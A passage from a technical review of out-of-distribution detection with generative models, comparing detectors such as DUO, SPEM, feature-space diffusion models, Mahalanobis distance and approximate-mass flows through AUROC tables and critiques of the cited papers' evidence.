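4. Use the stand-ins again to choose the weight $\gamma$ in the final score, $s(x) = \gamma z_R + (1 - \gamma) z_J$.

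The weight depends on how far the stand-ins shift each score and on the correlation $\rho$ between the scores on ID data:

$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta_R - \rho \Delta_J}{(1 - \rho)(\Delta_R + \Delta_J)}$$

For CIFAR-10, the stand-ins raised reconstruction error by $\Delta_R = 0.439$ standard deviations and sensitivity by $\Delta_J = 2.629$, with $\rho = -0.096$. This gives $\gamma = 0.206$, so sensitivity receives most of the weight. The formula maximises the distance between the average scores of the stand-ins and the ID data. It will choose poor weights if real OOD data shift the two scores differently from the stand-ins.

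The table shows how the two scores and their combination performed on some of the pairs, as AUROCs. The ID dataset comes first.

| Pair | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
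| Average of all 12 pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

Combining the scores helps on average, but it lowers the AUROC by 0.06 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Rotated photographs have a higher reconstruction error than the originals, whereas SVHN's house numbers have a lower one, so testing on the rotated stand-ins doesn't reveal the reversal. On CIFAR-100 against CelebA, the problem is partly the choice of layer and noise levels. When Javid and colleagues chose these using some CelebA images, the AUROC rose from 0.544 to 0.769. That version is only a diagnostic because it requires OOD data. Rotated images may also be poor stand-ins for OOD data when the ID images have no natural orientation, such as microscope images.

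DUO averaged 0.897, against 0.838 for EigenScore in the same paper. On four near-OOD pairs, which add TinyImageNet (small photographs of everyday objects and animals) to the two CIFAR datasets, DUO averaged 0.835 and EigenScore 0.794. But Shoushtari and colleagues had reported 0.849 for EigenScore on the same four pairs with tuned settings, so DUO's advantage on near-OOD data holds only when neither detector uses OOD images for tuning. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the two scored 0.876 and 0.880. These scores are indistinguishable because the test used only 500 images of each kind, which gives a standard error of about 0.01.

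The TinyImageNet results may overstate near-OOD detection. DiffPath scored 0.993 for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet but 0.554 against CIFAR-100, although both OOD datasets show similar kinds of object. DiffPath may be responding to traces left by shrinking the TinyImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels. DUO also scored higher against TinyImageNet (0.952) than against CIFAR-100 (0.876).

For larger images, Javid and colleagues used a network trained on 256 × 256 photographs of human faces. DUO scored 0.999 in both far-OOD tests, against animal faces and microscope images, while GEPC, the best alternative on average, scored 0.818 and 0.834. With a network trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet photographs, DUO scored 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against textures.

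Javid and colleagues also tested DUO on simulated robot movements, using diffusion models trained to plan them. It detected random movements almost perfectly. But when the ID data were recordings from throughout a controller's training, DUO scored only 0.51 to 0.58 at detecting movements by a moderately skilled controller, because the recordings already included similar movements.

DUO needs 197 evaluations per small image. It uses 192 to measure sensitivity (two for each of 32 directions at each of three noise levels) and five to measure reconstruction error. Javid and colleagues measured 0.28 seconds per image on one A100 graphics processor, about 34 times faster than EigenScore's 9.48 seconds. DiffPath needs only ten evaluations but took about as long as DUO, 0.29 seconds, because its evaluations have to run one after another, while DUO's can run in parallel.

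The papers by Javid and Rouzoumka share nine dataset pairs, and the table below averages each paper's AUROCs over them. The networks in Javid's paper were trained on the ID data, except that DiffPath used one CelebA network throughout. All of Rouzoumka's results come from one CelebA network.

| Detector | Evaluations per image | Average in Javid and colleagues | Average in Rouzoumka and colleagues |
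|---|---|---|---|
| Graham's reconstruction | 350 | 0.886 | 0.742 |
| Liu's inpainting | 10,000 | 0.816 | 0.868 |
| Multiscale score matching | 10 | – | 0.928 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.813 | 0.918 |
| SCOPED | 2, plus 2 Jacobian products | 0.803 | 0.892 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 0.925 | – |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.969 | – |

DUO has the highest average, but Javid and colleagues did not test multiscale score matching, which came close to EigenScore with far fewer evaluations and a network trained on faces. The two columns are not a matched comparison of detectors because the networks and images differ. DiffPath used a CelebA network in both papers, yet its AUROC for SVHN against CelebA was 0.979 in Rouzoumka's table and 0.328 in Javid's. Evidently, a different checkpoint or different image preparation can reverse a detector's result on the same pair of datasets.

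## How much of the detection comes from the generative model itself?

Many detectors that leave the generative model unchanged also use a second source, such as a file compressor, a background model or an image classifier trained on far more data. A good result from the combination doesn't show how much the generative model contributed. The simplest check is to test the second source as a detector on its own.

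Kim and Yoon ran this check on SPEM (semantic proportional entropy manipulation), a detector based on their finding that adding noise to the house numbers alone removed the likelihood inversion. A real detector doesn't know which inputs are OOD, so SPEM uses a pretrained classifier to guess:

1. Run the ID training images through ResNet-152, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and store their feature vectors as a reference bank. Cap unusually large feature values.
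2. Compute the test image's features in the same way, and find $\lambda$, its highest cosine similarity to any vector in the bank.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $(1 - \lambda)\alpha$ to the image, with $\alpha = 0.4$.
4. Compute the flow's log-likelihood for the noisy image, and flag the image if this is low.

SPEM adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to an image with a similarity of 0.95, and 0.08 to one with a similarity of 0.80. The extra noise raises the entropy of the less familiar inputs, which tends to lower their likelihood. SPEM works without retraining because both networks stay fixed and the reference bank needs no training, but it relies on the second network and the bank as well as the generative model.

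Kim and Yoon also tested two reduced versions. One gives the flow the noise without the image. The other drops the flow and uses $\lambda$ as the detection score. The table shows AUROCs for ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks. "Latent norm" is the typicality score that measures how far the length of the latent vector is from $\sqrt{d}$.

| ID / OOD | Likelihood | Latent norm | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
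|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.026 | 0.934 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.028 | 0.923 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.016 | 0.941 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.635 | 0.378 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.207 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
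| SVHN / CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.597 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.006 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.696 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

Similarity alone equals or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs. On the tenth, SVHN against CIFAR-100, SPEM leads by 0.0003.

In the noise-only result, the flow can rank the inputs without receiving the image because the strength of the noise already encodes the similarity. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with standard deviation $s$ has a length of about $55.4s$, which varies by only about 1.3% from one draw to the next. Anything that responds to the strength of the noise can therefore recover $s$, and with it $\lambda$. The flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, so it ranks the inputs almost exactly as $\lambda$ does. The length of the noise vector gives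 practically the same ranking without a flow.

With Glow in place of ResFlow, noise alone did at least as well as SPEM on all ten dataset pairs. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, removing the image and keeping only the noise raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.934.

Scores that use only the flow did much worse. Typicality of the log-likelihood had the highest average of these, at 0.841. The latent norm did well when SVHN was the OOD dataset but scored 0.006 on MNIST against FashionMNIST, because the latent vectors of nearly all the digits were further from the theoretical length than those of nearly all the clothing. Measuring the distance from the average ID length would probably have worked much better.

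### Does the flow add anything?

Kim and Yoon "do not claim that SPEM surpasses" similarity alone. They consider plain likelihood on the same flow the proper comparison because they aim to show that entropy drives a flow's likelihood. They add that similarity is nearly perfect on several pairs, which leaves the flow little room to improve on it.

To leave room for improvement, they replaced the measured similarities with random numbers that had a mean of 0.65 for ID images and 0.60 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. The random numbers alone give an AUROC of about 0.76. Using them, SPEM reached 0.816 for SVHN against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA.

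The random numbers were drawn independently of the image content, so the improvement must come from the flow. But SVHN is the ID dataset in all three pairs, and likelihood already works there. The same type of flow scored between 0.995 and 0.999 without added noise, so SPEM's noise destroyed most of the information the flow had about these images. The control also includes no pair with likelihood inversion, where the flow's own ranking is backwards and could pull the result below 0.76.

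A second experiment is more informative because it uses real similarities on images where they work imperfectly. Kim and Yoon used MNIST as ID data and digits with 15 kinds of corruption as OOD data. SPEM matched or beat similarity alone on 11 corruptions, but its largest gain was only 0.009, for altered brightness, while its largest loss was 0.020, for rescaled digits. Both did poorly on rotated digits, scoring about 0.62. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, they performed almost equally.

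On seven of the ten pairs, SPEM matched or beat k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), a standard detector that flags an image when even its closest neighbours in the reference bank are far away. But so did similarity alone, so this isn't evidence that the flow improves detection either.

Changing the classifier, or how SPEM uses it, has a much larger effect. Without the cap on large feature values, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN falls from 0.936 to 0.847. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the AUROC is 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152, all with the same type of flow.

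### When is low likelihood the best possible score?

If a classifier's features separate ID from OOD images so well, it makes sense to fit the density model to the features instead of the pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with a flow in 2020, and more recent work uses diffusion models.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a theoretical argument for likelihood as a detection score. Let $p_I$ be the ID density and $p_O$ the OOD density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible detector flags inputs with a high ratio

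$$r(x) = \frac{p_O(x)}{p_I(x)}$$

No other score catches more OOD inputs at the same false positive rate than the density ratio $r(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$. If OOD data are uniform, so that $p_O(x)$ equals a constant $c$ wherever ID data can occur, then $r(x) = c/p_I(x)$. Ranking inputs from lowest to highest ID density is then the same as ranking them from highest to lowest $r$, so it gives the highest possible AUROC.

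A uniform OOD distribution is sufficient for low likelihood to be the best score, but not necessary. In the Gaussian example, ID data follow $N(0, I)$. If OOD data follow the wider distribution $N(0, 4I)$, their density is proportional to $p_I^{1/4}$, so $r$ is proportional to $p_I^{-3/4}$ and low likelihood is still the best score. If they follow $N(0, 0.25I)$, as before, their density is proportional to $p_I^4$ and $r$ to $p_I^3$, so low likelihood ranks the inputs in exactly the wrong order.

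The uniformity assumption is badly wrong for pixels. Images drawn uniformly look like television static and have an entropy of 8 bits per dimension, far more than the house-number images in SVHN. The theorem is therefore consistent with likelihood inversion on SVHN.

Whether OOD data are uniform also depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues suspect that some transformation always makes them uniform, but leave this for future work. In one dimension, replacing each value with the share of OOD data below it does so. But this requires knowing the OOD distribution, and someone who knew it could compute the ratio directly. The theorem gives a condition under which likelihood is the right score, but no way to find features that meet it, so a given encoder's features have to be tested.

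### Density models compared with simple scores on the same features

To build a density detector on features, one runs the ID images through a fixed encoder, trains a small diffusion model on the resulting vectors, and computes the likelihood of a test image's vector by integrating the model's differential equation. The natural baseline is k-NN on the same vectors. As Järve and colleagues note, k-NN is itself a rough density estimate, because neighbours are far away where density is low. Comparing the two therefore tests whether a trained generative model improves on a rough density estimate, not whether density is useful.

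In experiments by Järve and colleagues, a k-NN baseline detected OOD data better than a diffusion model's likelihood did. They used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the ID classes and tested near-OOD and far-OOD detection with three ID datasets, and k-NN won all six comparisons. With CIFAR-10 as ID data the margins were small. k-NN scored 0.906 on near-OOD data and 0.930 on far-OOD data, and the diffusion model scored 0.873 and 0.917. With ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the diffusion model scored 0.522 and 0.638, compared with 0.816 and 0.932 for k-NN. Even a single Gaussian that ignores correlations between features scored 0.709 and 0.772. The Gaussian took under a minute to fit, while the diffusion model took about 19 hours to train. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small or poorly tuned for 200 classes.

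Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) got a better result in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They used the full 1,000-class ImageNet as ID data and averaged the AUROC over four OOD datasets. On features from a ViT, a transformer classifier, their diffusion model scored 0.952 and k-NN scored 0.925. On DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, the diffusion model scored 0.932 and k-NN 0.931. But k-NN scored higher on the other seven encoders, by 0.034 to 0.065 on the three convolutional ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that those three encoders' longer feature vectors, with 2,048 or more entries, may need a larger diffusion model. The comparison slightly favours k-NN, because they chose the best $k$ from ten values but used the same diffusion settings for every encoder.

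They also trained diffusion models of varying quality on the DINOv2 features, and the models that fit the ID data better also detected OOD data better. Li and colleagues had found the opposite with a Gaussian mixture on a classifier's features, so neither pattern holds for features in general. A better density model can help, but on DINOv2 it only made the detector as good as k-NN.

The encoder mattered more than the detector. The diffusion model's average ranged from 0.638 with MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, to 0.952 with the ViT. With any single encoder, the diffusion model, k-NN and a third label-free method differed by at most 0.065.

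A test on medical images in the same paper shows this even more clearly. The ID data were healthy tissue, and the detector had to flag tumours. With DINO, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, the diffusion model scored 0.613 and k-NN 0.608. With Uni, an encoder trained on microscope images of tissue, the two methods scored 0.894 and 0.884.

The supervised encoders in the ImageNet test may have an unfair advantage. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K as the encoders' training data, and its roughly 21,000 classes cover far more than the 1,000 ID classes. The encoders have therefore probably learned to recognise many of the things the detector should treat as unfamiliar.

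### Larger encoders shrink the difference

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, varied the size of the encoder and compared two very different detectors on its features. Their simpler detector computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the ID features and uses the Mahalanobis distance:

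$$s(z) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

Here $z$ is the feature vector of the test image. The distance weights deviations more heavily in directions where ID features vary little. It uses a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID data, so it needs no class labels.

The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and applies SCOPED's ratio of gradient size to curvature. The table shows average AUROCs with three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The small-image tests use six pairs of datasets from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CelebA and SVHN, and the ImageNet-200 tests use two near-OOD datasets.

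| DINOv3 encoder | Small images, Mahalanobis | Small images, ReSCOPED | ImageNet-200, Mahalanobis | ImageNet-200, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.707 | 0.614 |
| Base | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.797 | 0.834 |
| Large | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.887 | 0.882 |

On ImageNet-200, the difference between the detectors shrinks from 0.093 to 0.005, and moving from the small to the large encoder improves both by much more than that. The AUROCs are still well below 1, so a ceiling effect can't explain the convergence. The small-image results are less informative because both detectors are nearly perfect on most pairs. They are unlikely to come from resizing artefacts, since Barkley and colleagues first shrank all the small-image datasets to 32 × 32 pixels.

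The original SCOPED, which applies the same ratio to pixels, averaged 0.852 on those six pairs and scored 0.477 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. ReSCOPED scored 0.969 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 with features from the large DINOv3. The two versions also use different diffusion models, so the features may not account for the entire gain. But Mahalanobis distance scored 0.970 with the same features and no diffusion model.

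Barkley and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They used features from Qwen3 language models, with film reviews as ID data and other text collections as OOD data. On the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, Mahalanobis scored 0.939 and ReSCOPED 0.764. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.951 and 0.949. With BERT, an older and weaker language model, ReSCOPED was better than Mahalanobis at spotting unsupported requests to a digital assistant (0.815 against 0.791), but much worse on the film reviews (0.802 against 0.965).

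So far, a diffusion model seems to extract little extra information from good features. However, the comparison covers only two detectors, and other density models might still improve detection with large encoders.

### Combining several encoders

Since each encoder misses some kinds of change, a detector might use several. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhuyan, 2026) combines DINOv2, the classifier ResNet-50 and CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The method trains two diffusion models per encoder, one on raw features and one on standardised features. Like SITN, it converts each value to a quantile among held-out ID images and keeps the most extreme, here the lowest. A very low likelihood under one model is therefore enough to flag an image.

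Taking a minimum makes low values more common. If two quantiles are independent, the lower one falls below 0.05 for $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of ID images instead of 5%. Bhuyan corrects for this by converting each encoder's minimum to a quantile again before comparing encoders, then sets the final threshold on ID data.

The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The last column uses CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption as OOD data. For each encoder, the table lists the diffusion model that Bhuyan reports in the main comparison.

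| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model on CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| k-NN on CLIP | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Diffusion model on DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| k-NN on DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| Diffusion model on ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| k-NN on ResNet-50 | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |
| Combined diffusion models | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

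The combination is the only detector in the table that scores above 0.94 in every column. Its SVHN score falls to 0.829 without the CLIP encoder, its CIFAR-100 score to 0.830 without DINOv2, and its score on corrupted images to 0.834 without ResNet-50.

This shows that using several encoders helps, but not that using diffusion models does. On the same encoder, k-NN beats the diffusion model in seven of nine comparisons, sometimes by a wide margin. The paper does not report results for the three k-NN scores combined by the same rule, which would be the obvious test. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, k-NN on DINOv2 alone beats the combined diffusion models on both CIFAR-10 (0.930 against 0.892) and SVHN (0.881 against 0.806).

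The diffusion models did help predict what an encoder would miss. Bhuyan blurred ID images, added noise to them, and measured how far the average log-likelihood fell. Ranking the six models by the size of this drop gave the same order as ranking them by AUROC on corrupted photographs. This is partly expected, because blur and noise resemble some of the test corruptions, but the check needs no OOD dataset.

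### Is a density model on features plug-and-play?

A detector that uses a diffusion model of an encoder's features requires training a new generative model, even though the encoder stays fixed, so it is not plug-and-play. An existing flow or diffusion model for images can't be used instead, because it takes pixels as input rather than feature vectors.

Barkley and colleagues trained their density model in about two minutes, Ding and colleagues in 12 minutes, and Järve and colleagues in 3 to 19 hours, on different hardware. Mahalanobis distance and k-NN avoid this step, but they don't use a deep generative model.

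## What does changing the loss or the architecture achieve?

The clearest way to measure the effect of a training-time method is to compute the same detection score on an ordinary model and on a retrained one. *Improving Normalizing Flows with the Approximate Mass for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chali, Kucher and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for a score called approximate mass.

### Approximate mass

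The approximate mass of an input is the norm of the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the input:

$$s(x) = \|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\|$$

The norm of the log-likelihood's gradient with respect to the image measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes around that image. If the norm is 50, a step of length 0.01 in the steepest direction changes the log-likelihood by about 0.5 nats.

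Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed approximate mass as a detection score. An image can have high likelihood and still lie outside the typical set. They expect the density to change rapidly around such an image, so the gradient should be large. A high approximate mass is therefore supposed to mean little probability mass nearby, despite the name.

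The Gaussian example from earlier sections shows a gap in this argument. For a standard Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density at $x$ is $-x$, so the approximate mass is the length of $x$. The density peaks at the origin, so its gradient and the approximate mass are zero there, even though the origin is far outside the typical set. The OOD vectors are also shorter than the ID vectors, so a one-sided test that flags high values ranks the ID vectors as more anomalous than the OOD vectors.

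Grathwohl and colleagues had already found a similar problem in trained models. For models with a tractable likelihood, such as flows, approximate mass was anti-correlated with likelihood, and neither was a reliable detection score. Approximate mass has worked better for energy-based models, which give each input an unnormalised log-density. In *Non-Generative Energy Based Models* (2023), it was a better detection score than likelihood for both energy-based models tested, one of which was trained with approximate mass as an extra loss term.

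### Penalising steep likelihoods

Chali and colleagues trained a RealNVP flow on CIFAR-10 and compared the approximate mass of CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers as training went on. At first the house numbers had higher values, as intended, but later the order reversed. The authors blame overfitting. In their view, the likelihood of the training images rises too far above that of neighbouring points, which leaves steep slopes around ID images. They therefore add approximate mass to the loss:

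$$\min_\theta \; -\log p_\theta(x) + \alpha \, \|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\|$$

Both terms are averages over a batch of training images. Setting $\alpha = 2$ gave the best results, and the range of workable values was narrower for smaller models. If "best" refers to detection, OOD data influenced the training indirectly, through the choice of $\alpha$.

Training with this loss requires a second backpropagation because the penalty already contains a derivative. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with mean zero, whose only parameter is its standard deviation $s$. Its log-density is $-\log s - x^2/2s^2$ plus a constant. The first backpropagation gives the derivative with respect to $x$, which is $-x/s^2$, so the penalty is $\alpha |x|/s^2$. The second gives the derivative of the penalty with respect to $s$, which is $-2\alpha|x|/s^3$. This is negative, so widening the Gaussian lowers the penalty.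 Training a flow involves the same two steps with millions of parameters, and the second backpropagation has to run through all the steps of the first. Chali and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation but give no training times.

The same model in 3,072 dimensions shows what the penalty smooths. Suppose the ID data follow $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$ and the model is $N(0, s^2 I)$. Ordinary training gives $s = \sigma$. With the penalty, the best fit is

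$$s^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{2\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt{3072}}$$

For $\alpha = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, $s$ is 1.035, and the fit gets worse by only 0.002 bits per dimension. For $\sigma = 0.01$, $s$ is 0.029, almost three times too wide, and the fit gets worse by 0.89 bits per dimension. So the penalty barely changes the fit to broad distributions but makes the fit to narrow ones much too wide. Its effect also depends on the units, because dividing all pixel values by 255 makes the data narrower.

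The distribution of natural images is narrow in many directions because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. The penalty therefore probably lowers a flow's likelihood and may make its samples less sharp. Chali and colleagues report neither bits per dimension nor sample quality, so the size of these effects is unknown.

The toy model also casts doubt on the overfitting explanation. If $\sigma = 0.01$ and ordinary training shrinks $s$ from 0.1 to the correct value of 0.01, the approximate mass of ID data rises from about 55 to about 5,500, even though the model is becoming more accurate throughout. House numbers contain more flat patches than CIFAR-10 photographs, so their neighbouring pixels differ less. A flow that has correctly learned how much neighbouring pixels differ in CIFAR-10 could give house numbers smaller gradients for that reason alone. Comparing training photographs with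 held-out ones would test for overfitting better than comparing photographs with house numbers.

### What the penalty changed

Chali and colleagues then used approximate mass as a one-sided detection score on flows trained with and without the penalty. The table shows the AUROCs.

| ID / OOD | Ordinary RealNVP | Penalised RealNVP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.0008 | 0.969 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.977 | 0.994 |

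In the first row, the ordinary flow's AUROC of 0.0008 means that it already separates the two datasets almost perfectly, but with the order reversed. Flagging low values instead of high ones would give 0.9992, which is better than the penalised flow's AUROC.

Nobody could choose that direction without OOD data, though. On FashionMNIST against MNIST, the ordinary flow already has the intended order, and flipping the sign would reduce its AUROC to 0.023. (The paper's text says that the order was wrong for both pairs, which its own figure of 0.977 contradicts.)

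A two-sided test avoids the choice of sign. Chali and colleagues did not try one on the ordinary flow, but we can use their figures to bound the share of SVHN house numbers it would miss. Suppose the test flags images with values in the lowest 2.5% or the highest 2.5% of the ID values, for a false alarm rate of 5%. Let $q$ be the share of house numbers above the lower cut-off, which are the only ones the test could miss. In a random pair of one photograph and one house number, the photograph is below this cut-off and the house number above it with probability $0.025q$. In every such pair the house number has the higher approximate mass, and that happens in only 0.08% of all pairs. So $0.025q \le 0.0008$, and the test would miss at most about 3% of the house numbers.

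A two-sided test on the unchanged flow would catch at least about 97% of house numbers. The published figures for the penalised flow imply that it catches at least 95% at the same false alarm rate. For this pair of datasets, retraining made the scores differ in the expected direction, but there is no evidence that it made the datasets easier to separate.

The two-sided test also has weaknesses. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the same argument gives no useful bound. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the order of the values reversed during training, so the two datasets must have had similar values at some point, and a two-sided test on that checkpoint would probably detect little. The penalty would therefore be worth having if it reliably kept OOD values above ID values.

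It doesn't always do so. Chali and colleagues also trained penalised flows on a single class and treated the other classes of the same dataset as OOD. A flow trained on the digit 1 had an AUROC of 0.064, another reversal. The average over the ten MNIST digits was 0.752, compared with 0.973 for GradCon, a detector based on a VAE's gradients, and 0.975 for OCGAN, which is based on a generative adversarial network. On single classes of CIFAR-10, the penalised flows averaged 0.761, better than GradCon (0.664) and OCGAN (0.657), but detection was still weak.

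### How strong is the comparison with other detectors?

Chali and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.976 for the penalised flows over nine pairs of datasets, "an improvement of 16%" on the best baseline. That percentage is relative to the baseline's score of 0.840, and the absolute improvement is 13.6 percentage points. The improvement comes entirely from the six pairs with CIFAR-10 as ID data. On the three FashionMNIST pairs, the penalised flow averaged 0.988, slightly behind two of the baselines at 0.990 and 0.993.

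All three baselines are detectors for classifiers: Generalized ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and the energy score. The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), combines a classifier's raw outputs $f_y(x)$ for the classes $y$ into one number:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)/T}$$

It can be computed from any trained classifier or used as a loss to fine-tune one. Chali and colleagues used the fine-tuned version, with SVHN or MNIST as training outliers. Beating these baselines is evidence about how flows compare with classifiers, but shows little about whether a flow needs the penalty. Scores for unchanged flows, such as DoSE, would be a more relevant comparison.

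Some of the baseline figures cannot be right. For CIFAR-10 against iNaturalist, the energy score has an AUROC of 0.647 and a true negative rate of 0.872 at a true positive rate of 95%, so its ROC curve reaches 0.95 at a false positive rate of 0.128. Because a ROC curve never falls, the area to the right of that point, and therefore the AUROC, must be at least $0.95 \times 0.872 = 0.828$.

AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of ID to OOD images, but Chali and colleagues also say that it is only meaningful when there are equally many of each, and present their balanced test sets as a methodological contribution. Their figures for AUPR, which does depend on the ratio, suggest that the energy baseline's test sets were not balanced. On iNaturalist plants, the baseline has an AUROC of 0.587. With balanced classes, the highest possible AUPR at that AUROC is about 0.77, which occurs when 58.7% of the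 positives rank above every negative and the rest rank below every negative. The reported AUPR is 0.881. Seven of the nine energy results exceed the corresponding limit.

The penalised flow's AUROC on CIFAR-10 is surprisingly uniform, between 0.968 and 0.978 on house numbers, textures, traffic signs, scenes, animals and plants. CIFAR-10 consists largely of animals, and the penalised flow did poorly at telling one kind of object from another in the single-class tests. It is therefore probably responding to low-level image statistics, which could include traces of shrinking large photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. Chali and colleagues likewise conclude that approximate mass is more sensitive to low-level features than to what an image shows.

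### A two-sided score on ordinary and modified flows

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, come closer to the missing two-sided test. They standardise the log-likelihood and the approximate mass by their means and standard deviations on the training data, and add up the distances from the mean:

$$s(x) = \left| \frac{\log p_\theta(x) - \mu_L}{\sigma_L} \right| + \left| \frac{\|\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\| - \mu_T}{\sigma_T} \right|$$

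They call approximate mass "typicality", but it differs from the typicality test for likelihoods. An image whose log-likelihood is one standard deviation above the mean and whose approximate mass is three standard deviations below its own mean scores 4. The score requires only one backpropagation per image and no change to the model.

They also built a new flow, CovariateFlow, to detect covariate shift, by which they mean changes such as blur or noise that leave the content of an image intact. It splits an image into a blurred version and the fine detail the blur removed. A flow with 16 coupling layers then models the detail given the blurred version. They reason that faults in a camera or sensor mostly affect fine detail, and that a small flow can model this detail better than whole images.

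The table shows average AUROCs for both flows on corrupted copies of the ID images, with 19 kinds of corruption for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet-200, each at five levels of severity.

| Flow | Detection score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Likelihood | 0.577 | 0.362 |
| Glow | Approximate mass | 0.416 | 0.510 |
| Glow | Two-sided sum | 0.693 | 0.645 |
| CovariateFlow | Likelihood | 0.583 | 0.255 |
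| CovariateFlow | Approximate mass | 0.455 | 0.618 |
| CovariateFlow | Two-sided sum | 0.749 | 0.723 |

Changing only the score improved Glow by 0.116 on CIFAR-10 and 0.135 on ImageNet-200, compared with the better of the two one-sided scores. Changing the architecture as well added 0.056 and 0.078, respectively. With likelihood as the score, the new architecture made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and gave much worse results on ImageNet-200.

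The sum works because the two scores fail on different corruptions. Noise lowers the likelihood, so likelihood detects it well, but blurred and recoloured images get high likelihood. Approximate mass detects blur and colour changes but misses noise. Viviers and colleagues recommend plain likelihood if only noise is expected, and CovariateFlow with the two-sided sum otherwise. Since the sum combines both scores, its results don't show how well a two-sided test on approximate mass alone would work.

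More recent work has weakened the case for the new architecture. SITN, the 2026 test of latent noise, works with ordinary continuous flows and averages 0.85 on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, well above CovariateFlow's 0.749. The two studies may have weighted the corruption severities differently, but plain likelihood scored about the same in both.

CovariateFlow also can't generate a whole image from scratch. It only generates fine detail for a given blurred image, so someone who needs samples would have to keep the original flow as well.

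### Coupling layers that cannot copy their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues attributed flows' poor out-of-distribution detection to the way they predict pixels from their neighbours and pass hidden information between coupling layers. To address this, they tried two changes to RealNVP's architecture, while keeping the ordinary loss and still using plain likelihood as the detection score.

One change is to the mask, which determines which pixels each layer updates and which it uses to do so. The cycle mask divides the image into four quadrants, and each layer updates one quadrant using the previous one. Most pixels in a quadrant have no neighbours in the quadrant used to update them, so a layer can't just copy nearby colours. Information about a quadrant also has to pass through four layers before the flow can use it to update the same quadrant, which makes that information harder to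 preserve.

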